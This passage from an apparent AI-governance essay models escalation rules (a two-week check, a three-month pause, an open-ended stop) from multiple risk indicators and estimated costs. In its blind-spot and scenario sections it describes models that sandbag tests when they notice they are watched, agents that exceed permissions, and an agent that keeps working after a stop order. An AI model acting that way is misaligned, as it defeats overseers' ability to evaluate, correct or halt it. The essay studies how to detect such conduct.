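| Three-month pause | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Open-ended stop | never worthwhile | 29% | 2.9% |

In the middle column, a three-month pause has a cost ratio of about 130 compared with doing nothing, close to the ratio of 100 in the weapons-test example. If a year's halt cost society $50 billion, the harm from a miss would be $200 billion, $2 trillion and $20 trillion in the three columns. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would cause $20 trillion of harm if each death counted as a loss of $2 million. Property damage of $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, would equal the cost of a week's halt, which is too little to justify the two-week check.

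If competitors would cause nine-tenths of the harm anyway, a developer in the 40-year column should use the lines for 4 years.

In the middle column, the line for an open-ended stop is about 150 times as high as the one for a check. Such a wide gap has a precedent in nuclear safety. Koessler and colleagues report that UK regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

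Casper and colleagues also match the response to the evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it strengthens the case for a process rule that would produce better evidence. For example, requiring developers to register very large models would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

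The two sides partly agree here. Narayanan and Kapoor include early-warning systems, transparency and incident reporting among policies that would help however AI develops. The two-week check goes a little further because it also delays the use of a model, but the delay is short enough that people who disagree greatly about catastrophe could accept it.

### When five indicators share a blind spot

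The hospital example showed that requiring two of five equally good indicators can work well, but that calculation assumed the indicators fail independently, which they may not. A model that recognises when people are watching it might perform poorly on capability tests, stay within its permissions and respect its safeguards, all for the same reason. If all five indicators rely on one company's records, poor record-keeping can also prevent any of them from triggering.

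Suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases none of the five indicators can fire. In the other 90%, each still fires 70% of the time, and each still fires in 5% of harmless cases. The miss rate of a one-strike rule then rises from 0.2% to about 10%, and that of a two-of-five rule from 3% to about 13%.

The developer could compensate by lowering every indicator's threshold. With tests of the same quality, each indicator could then have a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Or the developer could add a sign with a different basis that appears in half of all dangerous cases, including those in the blind spot, and in 1% of harmless ones. This sign alone would be enough to escalate. The table compares the options for 1,000 cases.

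| Rule | Dangerous cases missed (of 20) | Harmless cases stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five, no shared blind spot | 0.6 | 22 |
| Two of five, shared blind spot | 2.6 | 22 |
| One of five, shared blind spot | 2.0 | 222 |
| Two of five with lower lines, shared blind spot | 2.0 | 161 |
| Two of five plus the added sign, shared blind spot | 1.3 | 32 |

Adding the extra indicator halves the misses and produces ten more false alarms, whereas lowering the thresholds prevents fewer misses and produces about 140 more false alarms. Adjusting the thresholds doesn't help when none of the indicators can detect the danger. A developer may not notice this problem in its own data, because it calibrates its indicators on the dangerous cases it knows about.

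A shared blind spot also weakens the evidence of safety when none of the five indicators fires. The probability of danger then falls from 2% to 0.27%, instead of the 0.006% it would reach if the indicators were independent. That is still above the 0.19% threshold for a two-week check in the middle column. On these assumptions, every new frontier model should have the check, even if no indicator has fired.

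The shared blind spot also strengthens the case for a hybrid rule. Suppose a severe sign appears in 20% of dangerous cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, like the extra sign in the hospital example. If it appears when none of the five ordinary indicators does, the probability of danger is only 1.3% if the indicators are independent, but 35% if they share the blind spot.

Outside evaluators using tests the developer hasn't seen, victims of incidents, or whistleblowers might provide useful signs with a different basis. But outside evaluators may depend on information from the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

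The 10% figure is a guess. If the shared blind spot covered only 1% of dangerous cases, the two-of-five rule would miss about 4%, and adding another kind of evidence would help much less.

### How developers can steer towards the lines

People who know where a threshold is can change their results, sometimes without meaning to. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low risk estimates. Suppose staff rerun every test that raises an alarm, because they believe the alarm is a mistake, and keep the second result. If the two results are independent, each indicator's hit rate falls from 70% to 49%. With the shared blind spot, the two-of-five rule then misses 28% of dangerous cases instead of 13%.

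Release timing can have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues propose a line for AI research at five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. They calculate the rate by dividing the gain in capability score between two models by the time between their releases. Their baseline for Anthropic is about 16.4 points a year. A model that scored 21 points above one released three months earlier would put the rate at 84 points a year, or 5.1 times the baseline. Releasing it a month later would lower the rate to 63 points a year, or 3.9 times the baseline, which is below the line.

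Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases. Their fivefold threshold also misses slower accelerations. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year would never reach it, yet yields 12 extra months of progress, the same as five times the normal rate for three months. Counting the extra months would catch both.

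A result close to a threshold needs particular care. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped experts with biological protocols, Claude Opus 4 improved the experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 2.1, and a minor scoring decision could determine whether the trigger fires. Nothing suggests that Anthropic steered the result.

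Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to choose their own measures and protect their criteria against gaming. A regulator could publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the test was fair, so an independent reviewer should be able to see the questions.

### An illustrative hybrid rule

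Each indicator in the illustrative trigger has an ordinary line, and four also have a more severe line that is enough to escalate alone.

| Indicator | Ordinary sign | Sign that is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Outside evaluators put the chance that the model has crossed a threshold at 10% or more | The model has crossed the threshold and the required safeguards are missing |
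| Unauthorised behaviour | Agents seriously exceed their permissions in more than 1 in 10,000 sessions | An agent keeps working after its operators try to stop it |
| Safeguard failures | Expert testers get past the safeguards within 40 hours | Someone steals the model's weights |
| Incident clusters | At least ten incidents with the same cause in three months, when six are normal | None |
| AI research speed-up | Twice a fixed baseline rate for at least four months | A year's extra progress within twelve months |

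The response has three steps:

1. With one ordinary sign or none, outside evaluators check each new model for two weeks before the developer uses it widely.
2. With two ordinary signs, or one sign that is enough alone, the developer pauses work on the model and its successors for up to three months.
3. With three or more ordinary signs, the developer stops that work until it meets the exit condition. The same happens if evaluators can't explain a severe sign by the end of step 2.

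At the costs in the middle column, one ordinary sign or none justifies a check, because the probability of danger is about 0.3%. Two signs raise it to 10%, which justifies a pause, and three raise it to 83%, which justifies an open-ended stop. A severe sign alone raises it to about 35%, just above the 29% threshold for an open-ended stop. The rule still starts with a pause in that case, because the developer can extend a pause but can't recover time lost to an unnecessary stop.

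The severe signs reduce the expected misses from 2.6 to 2.0 per 20 dangerous cases and add about one false alarm per 1,000 cases. Lowering all five lines would reduce misses by the same amount but add 140 false alarms.

#### Deadlines and exit conditions

The default at the deadline should depend on the step. After the two-week check, work goes ahead unless the evaluators object in writing. A pause or stop stays in force at its deadline, but the authority must publish its reasons for keeping it, and do so again every three months during an open-ended stop.

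To leave step 2 or 3, the developer must bring the probability of danger below 1%. This is lower than the 1.8% at which a pause begins, so small changes in the evidence are less likely to switch the trigger on and off. After two ordinary signs, the developer needs evidence about 11 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Passing a single test could provide it if harmless models passed 90% of the time and dangerous ones 8%.

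After three ordinary signs, the evidence has to be about 500 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. Three such tests would be enough only if they failed independently. If one trick could defeat all three, the developer would probably have to change the model or its safeguards. Tests run during the restriction should also cover what the model could do without it.

Clearance shouldn't last indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. For example, a clearance might lapse when the developer gives a model access to new tools.

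#### Who runs the checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes how outside checks might work. It follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, under a law based on the organisation's August 2026 blueprint for regulating advanced AI. In the scenario, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at the company permanently, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks.

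Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Separate federal evaluators then have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, using tests the company has never seen. If they find nothing, Unicorn may go ahead. The evaluators can extend their deadline only for a stated cause.

In the story, they find that the model has crossed Unicorn's own threshold for cyber-attacks, though the company's tests had put it just below. Unicorn has seven days to submit a plan for more thorough testing and stronger safeguards. Internal use stops in the meantime because Unicorn's published safety framework requires it, so no emergency order is needed.

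The company also reports each quarter how much of its AI research it has automated, and the examiners file their own estimates. A large difference would alert the regulator to a mistake or to steering. When automation in one category rises by more than 40%, Unicorn has to notify the government within four business days.

These arrangements would supply much of what the illustrative trigger needs, especially tests with a different basis and a deadline for the evaluators. But the dispute between Unicorn and the regulator never becomes public, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the company had met a proper exit condition. It would help to publish a short notice giving the reason for a pause and the test that ended it, without revealing trade secrets. Examiners who spend years inside a company may also come to share its assumptions, which is a good reason to keep the evaluators separate.

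### Three scenarios at three costs

In the first scenario, evaluators estimate a 15% chance that a new model could help novices make a known biological weapon. The model's filters work and none of the other four indicators has been triggered, so there is one ordinary sign.

The model gets only its two-week check. As in the hospital example, one sign leads to the same response as none under the count. That is hard to accept for capability tests in particular, since a model can't cause much harm with a dangerous ability it lacks. A weighted total could give these tests more influence, but developers don't have the data to set the weights.

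In the second scenario, an agent breaks into another company's servers and keeps working for an hour after its operators try to stop it. This is a severe sign that also counts as unauthorised behaviour, and the probability of danger is about 34%. The developer should pause for at least three months even if a miss is only as bad as 4 years of halted work.

OpenAI's training stop in September 2026 had some of these features, including the reported kill-switch failure, but it lasted only 11 days. Restarting that early fits the illustrative rule only if the attacks on OpenAI's own defences and the repairs that followed provided enough evidence to meet the exit condition. Otherwise, the early restart would imply that a miss is no worse than about two years of halted work, or that the initial probability of danger was much lower than 34%.

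The third scenario combines a cluster of incidents with faster research. A developer has had 11 incidents with the same cause in three months. Its models are also improving at 2.66 times the baseline rate, the figure Anterola and colleagues calculated for Claude Mythos Preview over about four months. That is well below their fivefold threshold, but here it counts as an ordinary sign. With two signs, the probability of danger is 10%.

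The two signs might share a harmless cause. A large new investment could pay for faster research and bring in many more users, who would report more incidents. If that happened in 2% of harmless cases and always produced both signs, the probability of danger would be only about 1.2%. Measuring incidents per user would remove much of this problem.

| Scenario | Probability of danger | Response if a miss equals 4 years of halted work | 40 years | 400 years |
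|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability warning alone | 0.3% | none | two-week check | three-month pause |
| Agent that keeps working after a stop order | 34% | three-month pause | open-ended stop | open-ended stop |
| Incident cluster and faster research | 10% | two-week check | three-month pause | open-ended stop |
| The same, allowing for an innocent common cause | 1.2% | none | two-week check | three-month pause |

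The responses are based on the cost lines alone and don't include the rule's allowance for starting with a pause after a severe sign. The agent that keeps working is the easiest case, because even the lowest cost leads to a long pause. In the third scenario, people who disagree about the costs could agree that both signs are present and still want anything from a two-week check to an open-ended stop.

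Officials can also easily miss a cluster of incidents as it happens. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both came to light after the Hugging Face incident in July. A count based on what officials knew each month would have left them out. The trigger should therefore count incidents by the date they happened and be recalculated when a late report arrives.

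### The inputs nobody has measured

No developer has published the hit rate or false-alarm rate of any of the five indicators, and nobody knows how often all five miss a dangerous model. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find no test that covers the whole path to an attack, is widely accepted and is hard enough that models can still score higher. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to check an estimate against.

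The costs are almost as uncertain. OpenAI has described what its pauses cost the company, but not what a false alarm would cost its users or the public. The share of harm that a pause prevents depends on competitors, whose plans are mostly secret. Better data can't fully settle how much risk to accept, because the answer depends partly on values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes this question among the field's unresolved problems.

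In the illustrative trigger, a tenfold error in either the base rate or the cost of a miss usually changes the response by one step. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for the rule, but estimates that are wrong by a factor of a hundred are not. An authority could publish the response for several base rates and costs, as in the scenario table, so that critics can see which assumption the decision depends on.

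Researchers could start to measure the shared blind spot now. They could train models to conceal a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, mix them with ordinary models, and count how often all the indicators miss the concealed ability. They would need many models, because even if at least one indicator caught each of the first 30 concealing models, the blind spot could still cover almost 10% of such cases, at 95% confidence. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that emerged in training.
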